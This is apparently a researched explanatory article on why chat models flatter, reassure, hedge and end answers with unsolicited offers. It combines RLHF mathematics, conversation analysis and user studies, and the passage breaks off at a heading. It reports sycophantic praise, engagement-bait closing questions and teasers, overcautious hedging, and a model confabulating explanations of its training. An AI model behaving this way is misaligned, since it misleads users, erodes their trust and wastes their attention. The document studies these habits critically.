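# Chatbot habits that users find manipulative or condescending: how to diagnose, measure and change them

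## How chat models acquire a manner of speaking, and how talk is analysed

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer written messages in ordinary language. Their manner of speaking includes conversational habits, which are moves a model makes across many conversations whether or not the occasion calls for them. Many users take some of these habits as flattery, bait or condescension. Explaining why requires some knowledge of how training gives a model its manner, and of conversation analysis, the close study of how people build talk turn by turn.

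Suppose a user asks, "At what temperature does water boil in Denver?" and the model answers, "Great question! And don't worry, lots of people find this confusing. It can depend on several factors, but water there generally tends to boil at around 95 °C. Would you like me to put together a guide to cooking at altitude?"

The user wanted a number, and the reply added four other things. "Great question!" is praise. Praise that the question doesn't deserve is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the situation warrant. "Don't worry, lots of people find this confusing" is a reassurance preface, an opening that comforts the user before answering, although this user had shown no worry. "It can depend on several factors" and "generally tends to" are hedges, wording that weakens a claim or the speaker's commitment to it. (The hedge is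 true, since air pressure shifts the boiling point slightly with the weather, but it doesn't help someone who wants a figure.) The last sentence is an unsolicited offer, a proposal to do something more that the user neither asked for nor hinted at. Nobody would mind a teacher saying any of this to a nervous pupil, but it is puzzling that a program says it in reply to a question about boiling water.

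### From text prediction to an assistant

Every chat model begins as a base model, a network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A base model has no manner of its own and continues any text in the style of that text. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an early 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of a base model that receives "What's the capital of France?" It may well continue by asking for the capitals of Germany, Italy and the UK, because lists of such questions are common in its training text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows actual output from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling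 law and an international convention on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the full course of later training, replied to the same words with two tidy sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

Developers call that later training fine-tuning, or post-training when they mean the whole of it. The standard method dates from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

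A chat model starts to acquire its manner of speaking during supervised fine-tuning. People write the answers they would want an assistant to give, and developers continue the same next-token training on these example dialogues. InstructGPT's set had about 13,000 prompts. The model learns to answer questions instead of extending them, and it also picks up some of the writers' manner, because the training makes every word of the examples more probable, including courtesies.

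An example dialogue shows one good answer but not which of two good answers is better, so developers also collect preference data, which are records of which answers people preferred. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The labellers were about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To limit costs, the researchers had only one labeller judge most comparisons. The labellers followed the researchers' instructions, but they had not written the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted without seeing the setting in which anyone would read the answer.

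Such comparisons select heavily for style. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A model could bluntly advise the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, or it could first acknowledge that this sounds stressful and that the reaction is normal, then give the same advice. Most labellers would probably choose the warmer reply, with good reason, since the user has said they are panicking. It is far from certain that a model trained on that choice learns to distinguish this user from the Denver user, who expressed no panic.

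### Scoring answers by comparison

People cannot rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second model to predict which answers people would choose. This reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number, the score r, for a prompt and an answer.

The link between scores and choices comes from an old statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength. With strengths written as exp(r), which lets the scores take any value, a line of algebra gives

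P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose two answers to the Denver question are identical except that A opens with "Great question!", and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 1.0. The difference is 0.2, so the predicted probability that labellers would pick A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 0.55. Scores of 101.2 and 101.0 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model on the labellers' pairs, one pair at a time, to give a higher probability to the choice they actually made.

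The data records which answer a labeller picked but not why, so a choice made for accuracy looks the same as one made because the answer was pleasant to read.

### How a small bonus spreads

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers do not let this run freely. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model pushed too hard towards it ends up with answers that score well and read badly, a failure that Lambert treats under the name over-optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. Leaving aside an extra term that protected performance on ordinary text, their training maximised the average of

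r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the probability that the new model gives to that answer, π₀ the probability that the supervised model gave it, and β the price of drift.

This expression has a known optimum. The new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Now take answers that differ only in whether they contain a certain phrase, and suppose the reward model adds a bonus b for the phrase. The odds of the phrase appearing are then multiplied by exp(b/β). If the supervised model used "Great question!" in 5% of its answers, the odds were 1 to 19. With the bonus of 0.2 from the example above, the result depends heavily on β:

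| Price of drift (β) | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 74% |
| 0.02 | about 22,000 | 99.9% |

Labellers who favour praise by only 55 to 45 can in this way produce a model that praises nearly every question. The numbers are illustrative and the calculation is idealised, because real training stops short of the optimum and the reward for a phrase is rarely independent of the rest of the answer. But training still amplifies the preference, even when no labeller holds it strongly.

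The argument requires the bonus for praise to be roughly constant from prompt to prompt. A better reward model would add it for a beginner's first working program and withhold it for a question about boiling water, and enough comparisons of the right kind might teach a model to do this. But if labellers mostly saw praise where it did little harm, a model that always scored praise slightly higher would fit their choices well enough. Training also didn't account for repetition. Each training episode for InstructGPT consisted of one prompt, one answer and one score, so nothing lowered the score of a compliment that the same user would read many times a week.

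OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasingly frequent use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in the company's audit, the reward tended to be higher for answers with a creature word than for answers to the same problem without one. The Nerdy option accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions in them. During training, creature mentions also increased, in nearly the same proportion, in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI attributes this partly to a loop in which the models' answers containing the tic went back into the supervised fine-tuning data, and a later round of training reinforced it. The formula above does not cover this kind of spread, which makes the problem worse. Separate evidence is needed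 to show whether praise, reassurance and closing offers arose the same way.

Training methods have changed since 2022. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the chat model directly on the pairs. This method, called direct preference optimisation, solves the same optimisation problem, so the argument about bonuses still applies. Models now supply many of the judgements that people used to make. A growing share of training rewards answers that a program can check, such as those in mathematics or coding. That stage is not aimed at manner, but it may still affect it. Sharan Maiya, a researcher who led an open-source project on training models' characters, told Understanding AI that "every piece of fine-tuning is character training".

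### Turns, pairs and preference

All this explains how a phrase can become frequent. Conversation analysis has better tools for studying how the phrase affects the person reading it. Sociologists developed the field from the late 1960s by transcribing recordings of ordinary talk in great detail and examining what the speaker was doing with each utterance at that point in the conversation.

The basic unit is the turn, the stretch of talk one person produces before another takes over. In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson described how speakers settle, as they go along, who talks next and for how long. They used the term "recipient design" for the way people choose their words, topics and much else to suit the particular person they are talking to. A conversational habit is close to the opposite of this. "Don't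 worry" sounds as if it were chosen to suit the hearer, but a hearer who was not worried is well placed to notice that it was not.

Many turns come in adjacency pairs, in which the first turn leads people to expect a particular kind of second turn. Pillet-Shore (2017), in *Preference Organization*, gives a recorded example. A man arrives at his aunt's house, she asks whether he wants a cup of coffee, and he replies that he would "absolutely lo:ve" one (the colon marks a drawn-out sound). Her question serves as an offer, and his reply accepts it. He could also have declined, but it would have seemed odd to reply "I love you too", which is Pillet-Shore's own example of a second turn that doesn't fit.

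People accept invitations differently from the way they decline them, as two more of her recordings show. When a woman called Bella asks her friend Ann to come and see her some time, Ann starts saying "I would like to" before Bella has finished. When Bella invites her over for coffee that same morning, Ann breathes in, laughs, says "Well", calls the invitation sweet, doubts that she can make it, and explains that she is running an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone. Conversation analysts call this difference preference structure. People give preferred responses, such as Ann's acceptance, promptly and plainly, and dispreferred responses, such as her refusal, with delay and excuses. When declining, people tend to say that they can't accept, as Ann does, because "I don't want to" would be harder on the other person.

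The pattern also occurs in other languages. *Multimodal Assemblies for Prefacing a Dispreferred Response* lists the French "ben" and the "nu" or "nå" of several other European languages as words used in the same way as Ann's "Well". Silence can serve the same purpose. People normally leave only 200 to 300 milliseconds between turns, so they notice a longer gap. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* describes a Toronto council meeting in 2013 at which a member asked Rob Ford, the mayor, whether he had bought illegal drugs in the last two years. Ford took eight seconds to say that he had, and news reports gave the pause as much attention as the admission.

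Departures from the usual form carry meaning too. A slow acceptance sounds reluctant, and an instant refusal with no excuse sounds rude. Agreement is not always the preferred response. Pomerantz and Heritage (2012), in *Preference*, note that people treat agreement as dispreferred after a self-deprecating remark such as "I'm hopeless at this". Pillet-Shore warns against fixed rules even for offers, because a guest who is offered the last piece of pie before the host has had any must consider more than whether to say yes.

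The word "preference" is easy to misread here because it has two unrelated meanings. In preference data, it means somebody liked one answer better than another. In conversation analysis, it means a regular difference in how people deliver alternative responses, whatever they like. Ann's refusal would be dispreferred even if she was delighted to stay at home that morning. Pillet-Shore (2023), in *Preference*, reports that most analysts use the term this way, while a minority ties it to the conventional ways people express personal wishes. The two senses can conflict. A labeller may well prefer, in the ordinary sense, an answer that flatly corrects the user's mistake, although correcting someone is a standard example of a dispreferred action.

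An analyst can tell that the aunt was offering coffee, rather than just asking for information, mainly because her nephew treated her question as an offer. Sacks and colleagues made it a rule to check the analyst's reading of a turn against the next speaker's response. That response shows how the next speaker understood the turn, and if the understanding is wrong, the first speaker can correct it in the following turn. If someone says "You've got paint on your sleeve" and the reply is "Oh, thanks", the listener took the remark as a helpful notice. If the reply is "I've been decorating all day, all right?", the listener took it as a criticism, whatever an outsider might think of the wording.

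The check shows only the understanding that people display, and a polite "thanks" can hide annoyance. It is also weaker in typed exchanges with a model than in the talk for which analysts devised it. Users often leave without replying, and a delay before the model's answer reflects computing time and has no social meaning. There is also no face to read, and *Facial signals shape predictions about the nature of upcoming conversational responses* (Emmendorfer and Holler, 2025) finds that listeners use faces to anticipate what kind of reply is coming. The method is still useful for such exchanges. *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model* (Okada, 2024) applied it to transcripts of non-expert users and found that they adopt a distinct set of strategies with a model and tend to treat it as a person.

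### Function, reception and intent

When users complain that a chatbot is manipulating them, they usually treat three questions as one, though each needs different evidence: what the turn does at its place in the exchange (function), how a given user takes it (reception), and what anybody meant by it (intent).

The closing offer in the Denver exchange shows how function, reception and intent differ. Its function is to make accepting or declining the expected next step for a user who had finished. That function stays the same whether a user says "yes please", closes the window or writes "stop asking me that", but the reception varies. The transcript can hardly establish intent. The people who wrote the labelling instructions, the labellers who made the choices and the managers who approved the product might have had one, and the evidence would be in documents and testimony.

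Well-intentioned training can produce an irritating habit. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed the factors involved, and said only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions were the cause. They had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning candour about the limits of one's knowledge, and the labellers may have rewarded hedging itself, which the reward model then learned. The goblins were even less intentional, as OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors.

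The same process can produce a move that works manipulatively even though nobody designed it to. Such a move gets a response by flattering people, unsettling them or playing on their curiosity, rather than by giving them a relevant reason. If praise makes labellers a little less critical of the answer that follows, they will choose praising answers a little more often, and training will multiply the praise. The process selects moves for their effect on people, whether or not anyone understands or notices that effect.

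Companies can still be responsible for a model's habits. Ouyang and colleagues observed in 2022 that a business might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which is not necessarily what those people want. If a company discovers what a habit does and keeps it because the figures look good, the habit is intentional from then on, even if it wasn't when it arose. But a transcript in which the model tries to elicit one more message is not evidence that the company made such a decision, and the habit could still be harmful even if the company sincerely denies making one.

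## Collecting and sorting users' complaints

Anyone who wants to change a chatbot's conversational habit first has to find out what people object to and why. A user who writes "It's patronising" could be objecting to a reassurance, a compliment or a disclaimer. The most useful complaints include the model's answer and the message before it, so that somebody else can see which words caused the trouble, but most complaints don't include them.

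Users complain in forum threads, through the feedback buttons in chat apps and in interviews. Researchers also run scenario studies, in which people compare prepared answers, and rating studies, in which people score answers one by one. Each of these sources misses some users, and not always the same ones.

### Complaints that people volunteer

Forum posts have the most vivid wording. *ChatGPT's Communication Patterns Have Become Problematic*, on OpenAI's community forum, complains that every answer ends by asking how the model should behave, which makes conversations "feel like customer service interactions". When the same user described a fault in the transcription tool, ChatGPT apologised as if it had betrayed their trust. "I wasn't asking for comfort," objects the user, who had only meant to describe a technical problem. *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT* criticises the "extreme hedging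 and over-caution" that followed a change of tone on 28 May, and calls phrases like "I understand why you think that way…" patronising. In *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a daily user compares closing questions to "scaffolding left up after the structure is built". The user accepts that they may help beginners and only wants a way to turn them off.

These posts show that the complaints exist and how people phrase them, but not how common they are. They come from people annoyed enough to write several paragraphs, and not from contented users or those who quietly left. The choice of forum was also partly accidental. The first writer went there on ChatGPT's advice, but the forum is meant for developers who build on OpenAI's models, and someone replied that the ChatGPT team doesn't monitor it.

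That writer also pressed ChatGPT to explain its closing questions, and it attributed them to "alignment training" intended to "invite feedback". An investigator should ignore such answers, because a chat model has no records of its training to consult and its explanation is a plausible guess.

Complaints can also fail to match what a model currently does. Some users insisted that ChatGPT flattered people as much as ever, but a TechRadar reporter ran five tests and found otherwise (*‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*).

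Feedback buttons reach many more people than forums do, but they collect much less information. Like a labeller's choice, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records no reason. It also misses annoyance that builds up slowly, since someone may like the first compliment and be sick of the twentieth without ever voting against any single answer. OpenAI has said it may have given such votes too much weight in shaping ChatGPT, according to *How AI chatbots keep you chatting*, a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told TechCrunch that what users like "in small doses" often leads to behaviour they don't like.

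### What Reddit users notice and do about it

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, used a far larger collection of 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, by 54,014 users, from the Reddit community r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. Many people who complain about flattery don't know the word "sycophancy", so the researchers searched for 73 words and phrases drawn from academic papers. They read posts and comments, gave passages short labels (138 at first), grouped the labels into themes, and estimated how common each theme was by counting words.

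Users often recognised sycophancy by stock phrases, such as superlatives in the first line and "Would you like me to..." in the last. Others tried to trick the chatbot by proposing business ideas they knew to be bad or by pretending to be somebody else. Some put the same question to Claude or Gemini, compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT, or reworded a question to see whether the answer changed. The tricks are better evidence than the stock phrases. Disliking "Beautiful!" shows only that the style annoys the user, but if the chatbot praises a plan the user knows to be worthless, they have reason not to rely on its praise when judging other plans.

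Many users who noticed the habit wrote standing instructions telling the model to challenge them. One learned to hide the answer they were hoping for, and asked about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of whether a banana had made them ill. Others skipped over the chatbot's compliments, moved to another model or stopped discussing personal matters with chatbots. Some users blamed the habit on training on human ratings or on the agreeableness of people in general, while many suspected a business decision to keep users engaged.

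Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.46% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 9.96% expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. These figures do not establish that users are evenly divided. The search terms included "conversation", "letter", "political" and "press", so much of the material may have had nothing to do with flattery. The researchers measured feeling with a dictionary of emotional words, which cannot detect sarcasm. They also warn that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more at ease with technology than the general public.

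The researchers also paraphrased every quotation to keep people from being traced. This makes the study good evidence of what users object to, but a poor source for the exact words of their complaints.

### What people notice when someone asks them

You can learn little from a forum about users who read "Great question!" and think nothing of it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for such users in *The Siren Song of LLMs* by showing people prepared answers. The study concerns "dark patterns", a term from interface design for tricks, such as hidden opt-outs, that steer people into doing things they might not otherwise do. The researchers extended the term to manipulative or deceptive language from a chatbot, whether or not anyone intended it.

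In video interviews, 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 each discussed 11 short scenarios. Each scenario had two answers to the same request, one with a dark pattern and one without, in random order. Participants were not told about this design. The interviewer asked whether anything in either answer felt manipulative or deceptive, and explained the pattern to those who saw nothing wrong. Participants then said which answer they preferred, how they would feel on receiving it, and who was responsible.

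Thirty-one of the 34 participants recognised the manipulation when a role-play with a 14-year-old turned sexual, and the same number did when the chatbot recommended products nobody had asked about. Only 17 noticed "excessive flattery", which was an inflated guess at the user's IQ, and 19 noticed "interaction padding". Some participants took the flattery for ordinary politeness. Others wanted only the answer and ignored the rest of the response. One, who rated her understanding of AI at 1 out of 5, admitted she would "immediately assume that the AI is right" about her intelligence.

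The researchers' definition of padding covers both long-winded answers and excessive follow-up questions, but their scenario was an overlong explanation of a simple coding bug. The padding figure is therefore not evidence that 19 in 34 people would see a closing question as manipulative.

The paper's totals don't agree with one another either. Its overall recognition rate is 310 cases out of 374, or 83%, but it also gives an average of about 7.5 scenarios out of 11, or 68%. In one count 17 people recognised the flattery, and in another 25 did. The higher figures may include people who saw the pattern only after the interviewer explained it. If so, the lower figures better reflect what users notice unaided. Even those may be too high, because participants who had heard one or two explanations could probably guess what to look for next.

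People who notice flattery don't always mind it. Of the 25 people in the larger count, eight preferred the flattering answer. One participant dismissed it as having "no real explanation—it's just flattery", but elsewhere described ChatGPT's compliments as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The scenarios can't reproduce repeated flattery, because each participant read only one flattering answer, which was addressed to somebody else.

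### When people think warmth is appropriate

Rating studies can cover many more answers. In March and April 2026, Kim, Bowler and Gatys generated 21,000 conversations for *Examining Human-Like Behaviors in LLMs*, each with five exchanges, between four widely used models and another model that played the user. Employees of a US technology company then judged 1,077 of the exchanges, with three people judging each. They marked which of 14 human-like behaviours the answer contained, and scored each one from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it was from a model and would have been from a person.

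The raters were least comfortable with models that claimed to have feelings, a body or a personal history, or that spoke of a relationship with the user. They were much more comfortable with warmth. They gave ratings of 4 or 5 86% of the time where they found empathy (691 ratings) and 85% of the time where they found agreement (566 ratings).

This seems to contradict the forum posts, but the simulated users in these conversations wanted advice on personal problems, emotional support, companionship, romance, role-play, small talk, or a discussion of the model's own nature. None asked why a piece of software was failing. The most common reason raters gave for approving of empathy was that the topic called for it, which it did not when ChatGPT consoled someone about a transcription tool. The models did adapt their empathy to the user to some extent, more than doubling it when the simulated user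 was isolated or had a low opinion of themselves.

The raters' comments are more informative than their average ratings. One rater thought "I'm here for you!" might make a user emotionally reliant on the model, and suggested "I'm here to help" instead. Another called it manipulative when a model told the user that a comparison was "very apt". A third thought an answer sounded "a bit like a sycophant" but still marked it appropriate. The raters were judging conversations between a model and a program acting as the user, so they were less well placed to feel patronised than a person being addressed would have been.

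### Users who enjoy the praise

Some people like being praised by a chatbot even though they know it is flattering them. Claire, one of the users in TechRadar's *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, distrusts the compliments but enjoys them "even as I'm rolling my eyes". Jade sent a chatbot a photograph of the night sky and liked that it responded with enthusiasm as well as information. Nadia, who had to revise for an exam three weeks after her father's death, found that Claude gave her "the right amount of grief counselling and exam prep".

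Noshin and colleagues found similar accounts from people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or loneliness. Some wrote that validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through autistic meltdowns, and a few credited it with saving their lives. These are self-reports with no comparison group, but they are a good reason not to treat every warm sentence as a defect.

Opinions can change with longer use, so a survey could count the same person as satisfied or angry depending on when they answer it. Everyone TechRadar spoke to who had relied heavily on a chatbot during a difficult period eventually found its support hollow or exaggerated. Luca began to wonder "am I being love bombed?", meaning showered with affection to gain influence. Abbey had been grateful for a chatbot's sympathy about her manager, but when she pasted in a conversation, it mistakenly took the manager's side, and she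 concluded that it would agree with anyone.

Long interviews are better at catching such changes. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 people in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. All 18 gave an initial interview, eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a final interview. Participants valued a cheap, immediate and non-judgemental listener, and several had no affordable alternative.

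Users also complained about how conversations ended. One said that "every chat ends with a series of questions", and another that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". A third told it to stop asking questions, and it sent another message, promising not to bother them. *I’ve told AI countless times to quit that servile tone*, a column by Eastwood (2026), describes a similar response when the tool is told to stop being servile: it replies by "snivelling". An extra question is a nuisance for a programmer, but one interviewee, who was already distressed, said that the continued questions "really made me spiral worse".

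The researchers recruited active users, so they missed people who had tried a chatbot for this purpose and given up. Their participants had also been reading about the subject. Some had written "anti-glazing" instructions ("glazing" is slang for flattery), one explained glazing to the rest of a focus group, and another had learned about research on manipulative goodbyes. That doesn't make their complaints wrong, but an investigator shouldn't assume that everyone who uses a fashionable word noticed the problem independently.

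### The trouble with "chatbait"

"Chatbait" can refer to different chatbot habits. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarises an experiment by Lila Shroff for the Atlantic, in which ChatGPT kept offering headache remedies, each supposedly quicker than the last. MediaCat UK uses the same label for an answer about the wolf cut, a shaggy haircut, because the answer ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" without naming it. But Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* also applies the term to "Want me to create a shorter summary?"

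The haircut answer ends in a teaser, an offer that hints at withheld information to get the user to send another message. If the mistake can ruin the haircut, the answer should have included it. The offer of a summary is different because it withholds nothing, and a user who doesn't want one loses only the second it takes to read the question.

The word also carries an accusation about motive. Slashdot's *AI Chatbots Are 'Juicing Engagement' Instead of Being Useful, Instagram Co-founder Warns* reports that Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, openly accused AI companies in 2025 of using follow-up questions to "juice engagement". Many Reddit users and several of the interviewees suspect the same. They may be right, but their suspicion is evidence only of how they perceive the questions.

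### From the complaint to the move

It is therefore best to record what the user accuses the model of (the charge) separately from what the model did (the move). The charge comes from the user's words, and the move comes from the model's answer when that answer is still available. The table sorts complaints under four charges: flattery, bait, talking down and evasion.

| Complaint in the user's words | Source | Move behind it | Charge |
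|---|---|---|---|
| "every chat ends with a series of questions" | Vecchione and colleagues | Closing question | Bait |
| "won't let you have the last word" | Vecchione and colleagues | Further message after the user has finished | Bait |
| "echoing your view so you stay engaged" | Shi and colleagues | Agreement | Bait |
| "Not all of my ideas are brilliant" | Vecchione and colleagues | Praise | Flattery |
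| "I wasn't asking for comfort" | *ChatGPT's Communication Patterns Have Become Problematic* | Apology and comfort after a technical remark | Talking down |
| "patronizing, forced phrases" | *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT* | "I understand why you think that way…" | Talking down |
| "extreme hedging and over-caution" | *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT* | Hedges and disclaimers | Evasion |
| "contrived" | *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT* | Closing question | None of the four: it sounds scripted |

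In the table, users describe three different chatbot habits as bait: asking a closing question, answering each goodbye with another message, and agreeing with everything. A developer who removed every closing question would satisfy the first interviewee, but the other two habits could remain. Users also feel talked down to for more than one reason. Comforting someone who has reported a software fault treats them as upset, while saying "I understand why you think that way" suggests that they are mistaken and delays explaining how.

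Users can also object to the same habit for different reasons. One person sees the closing question as bait, while another merely finds it contrived. Some of the sorting requires judgement. The user with the transcription fault complained of being misunderstood and never used the word "patronising", so a second reader might reasonably put that complaint in a different category. Two people should therefore sort the same complaints independently and reread the original exchange wherever they disagree.

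## Analysing unsolicited offers

Many complaints about bait concern an offer at the end of an answer. Yet people offer one another lifts, newspapers and cups of tea all day, and hardly anyone minds. Conversation analysts have recorded and compared many such offers, and their findings suggest five checks for a chatbot's closing offer:

1. Does the user's message show a need for it?
2. Does the wording suit the way that need came up?
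3. Does the offer reopen an exchange that had finished?
4. What does it cost the user to refuse?
5. Should the answer already have contained what the model is offering?

In an offer, the speaker proposes to do something for the hearer's benefit, whereas in a request the hearer would do something for the speaker's benefit. The wording doesn't always show whether a remark is an offer or a request. Clayman and Heritage (2014), in *Benefactors and Beneficiaries*, repeat an example from Susan Ervin-Tripp in which a small child comes up while you are chopping carrots and asks, "Can I help?" If the child is good at slicing carrots, this is an offer. If you fear for the child's fingers, it is a request for permission, because the child wants to help more than you want the help.

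Clayman and Heritage distinguish the benefits that a speaker's words imply (benefactive stance) from the benefits that would really follow (benefactive status). "Would you like me to put together a guide to cooking at altitude?" is worded as a favour to the user. If the user has no use for the guide, accepting would not help them, and a suspicious user will wonder who else it would benefit.

People can be just as suspicious of each other's offers. In one recording, Ilene asks Lisa, who runs a kennel and is looking after Ilene's dog, "d'you want me to come over and get her? or what". Lisa replies, "Well please yourself dear", treating the offer as something Ilene wanted for her own sake. Clayman and Heritage point out that Ilene could have said "collect her". "Come over and get her" draws attention to the trouble she would be taking, and "or what" makes her sound reluctant.

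### Finding a need

*Recruitment* (Kendrick and Drew, 2016) arranges the ways people get help on a continuum. At one end, someone asks outright. Further along, someone does or says something that leads another person to offer. At the far end, the helper anticipates the need. The first check is where the user's message falls on this continuum.

*The putative preference for offers over requests* (Kendrick and Drew, 2014) includes a clear case from the middle of the scale. Emma tells Lottie that she doesn't know what to do about her daughter, who had been depending on a lift to the bus depot on Sunday. Before Emma has finished or asked for help, Lottie says "I'll take her in Sunday".

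Lottie does less well in another call, which Clayman and Heritage quote. She asks whether Emma doesn't want her to come down the next day and take her to the beauty parlour. After a short silence, Emma says "What for?" and explains that she has just done her hair and it looks professional. An offer of help implies that the hearer lacks something, and this one implied that Emma's hair needed attention.

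Chatbots can make the same mistake. If a user pastes in a finished cover letter and asks whether a date is in the right format, an offer to make it more persuasive implies that the letter isn't persuasive.

Users can show a need without making a request. For example, a user who writes "I'm presenting this to the board on Monday and I've never made a slide" shows a need for help with slides. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water in Denver may be a cook, but the question doesn't show a need for recipes. The check is based on what this user wrote, which is much stronger evidence than a guess about what such users often want.

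### Fitting the wording to the need

*Offers of assistance* (Curl, 2006) found that the grammar of offers in telephone calls depended on where the need had come from. Callers who had rung to offer something used a conditional with "if". When speakers worked out from earlier talk that the other person could use help, although neither of them had treated the matter as a problem, they always used "do you want me to". When the other person had described a problem outright, speakers never used "do you want". Lottie's "I'll take her" fits this pattern.

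Speakers even correct themselves to keep to this pattern. Emma, who isn't fit to walk because her foot is bleeding, tells her sister Nancy that she would like to get some slippers. Nancy starts to say "do you want me to" and changes it to "can I get you something". Curl suggests that "do you want" might seem to accuse Emma of fishing for help. Hofstetter and Stokoe (2015), in *Offers of assistance in politician-constituent interaction*, have a simpler explanation. Emma has just said what she wants, so asking whether she wants it would make Nancy sound as if she hadn't been listening.

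Hofstetter and Stokoe recorded 80 conversations, by phone and face to face, at the office of a British Member of Parliament, where constituents bring problems with housing, benefits and neighbours. They found 250 offers of help. The staff sometimes asked "do you want me to" even though the constituents had described their problems openly. Curl's finding that this never happens therefore applies to her telephone calls, not to English in general.

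At the MP's office, the wording depended more on how far the case had got. Staff first offered help with "I can" or "do you want me to", which left the decision to the constituent. Once they had agreed a plan, they said "I will", as when a caseworker told a man with rats in his council house that she would chase the organisations responsible that day. If a constituent kept repeating the complaint instead of accepting help, staff tried "let me". It made practical sense to ask permission first, because staff were going to contact other organisations on the constituent's behalf and the constituent might already have tried what they had in mind.

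A chatbot needs permission to send an email or delete a file, but not to add a sentence. If the user has already asked for a summary, asking "Would you like me to write a summary?" is as inattentive as asking the question Nancy abandoned. A friend who hears about a problem says "I'll do it", and a chatbot can usually do the task in the same message.

"If you want, I can also..." is harder to judge. Curl's callers used "if" when they had rung to make the offer, and such callers explain themselves first. In an example from Kendrick and Drew, Leslie rings Mary, whose husband has lost his job. She hopes Mary doesn't mind her getting in touch, says where she met the husband, and describes a friend who went through the same thing and now finds people positions in the printing industry. By the time she says "if your husband would like their address", Mary knows why Leslie is making the offer and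 why she is making it to her. A chatbot's "if you want" seldom comes with such an explanation, but the wording is acceptable if the user can tell which part of their own message prompted the offer.

### Reopening a finished exchange

In *Opening up Closings* (1973), Schegloff and Sacks asked how people manage to stop talking. The rules for taking turns always provide for a next speaker, so they contain no way to end a conversation. Someone who just falls silent seems angry or brusque. Exchanging goodbyes solves part of the problem, but a goodbye in the middle of a topic is also abrupt, so people prepare for it.

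At the end of a topic, speakers often say "We-ell..." or "O.K." with a falling tone and add nothing. Schegloff and Sacks call this a possible pre-closing. The speaker passes, and the other person is free to bring up anything they haven't yet mentioned. If that person has nothing to add either, they reply "O.K." and the two can say goodbye. Otherwise the conversation goes on, sometimes for a long time. In one 85-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing came on page 20. Schegloff and Sacks see this as a merit of the device, because it is partly meant to let people raise what they would otherwise have left out.

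A closing offer occupies the same position but has nearly the opposite effect, because the model chooses the next topic instead of passing. The user is now expected to accept or decline, and the offer competes with any question they haven't yet asked. In *About follow up response generated for a question asked*, a user on OpenAI's forum writes that doubts often occur to them while they are reading an answer. The suggestion at the end then distracts them, and they have to scroll back up and reread the answer to recover the thought.

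People also make offers late in a conversation. Kendrick and Drew plotted 58 offers and 39 requests by their position in English and American phone calls, and found that requests were most frequent near the beginning and offers towards the end. A late position is therefore not a fault in itself, but the content of the offer matters. Most conversations at the MP's office also closed with an offer, which the staff had already made and were repeating so that both sides could confirm what would happen next. A chatbot's closing offer, by contrast, usually introduces something new.

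Typed chat also lacks the problem that pre-closings solve, because a user who has an answer can close the window without anyone taking the silence for anger. Schegloff and Sacks note that not all talk comes in single conversations with a beginning and an end, and a thread that the user may resume next week is arguably an exception. The model can therefore stop when the answer is complete without seeming rude. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* favours this, saying that some people "just want a quick answer to a simple question".

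### The cost of refusing

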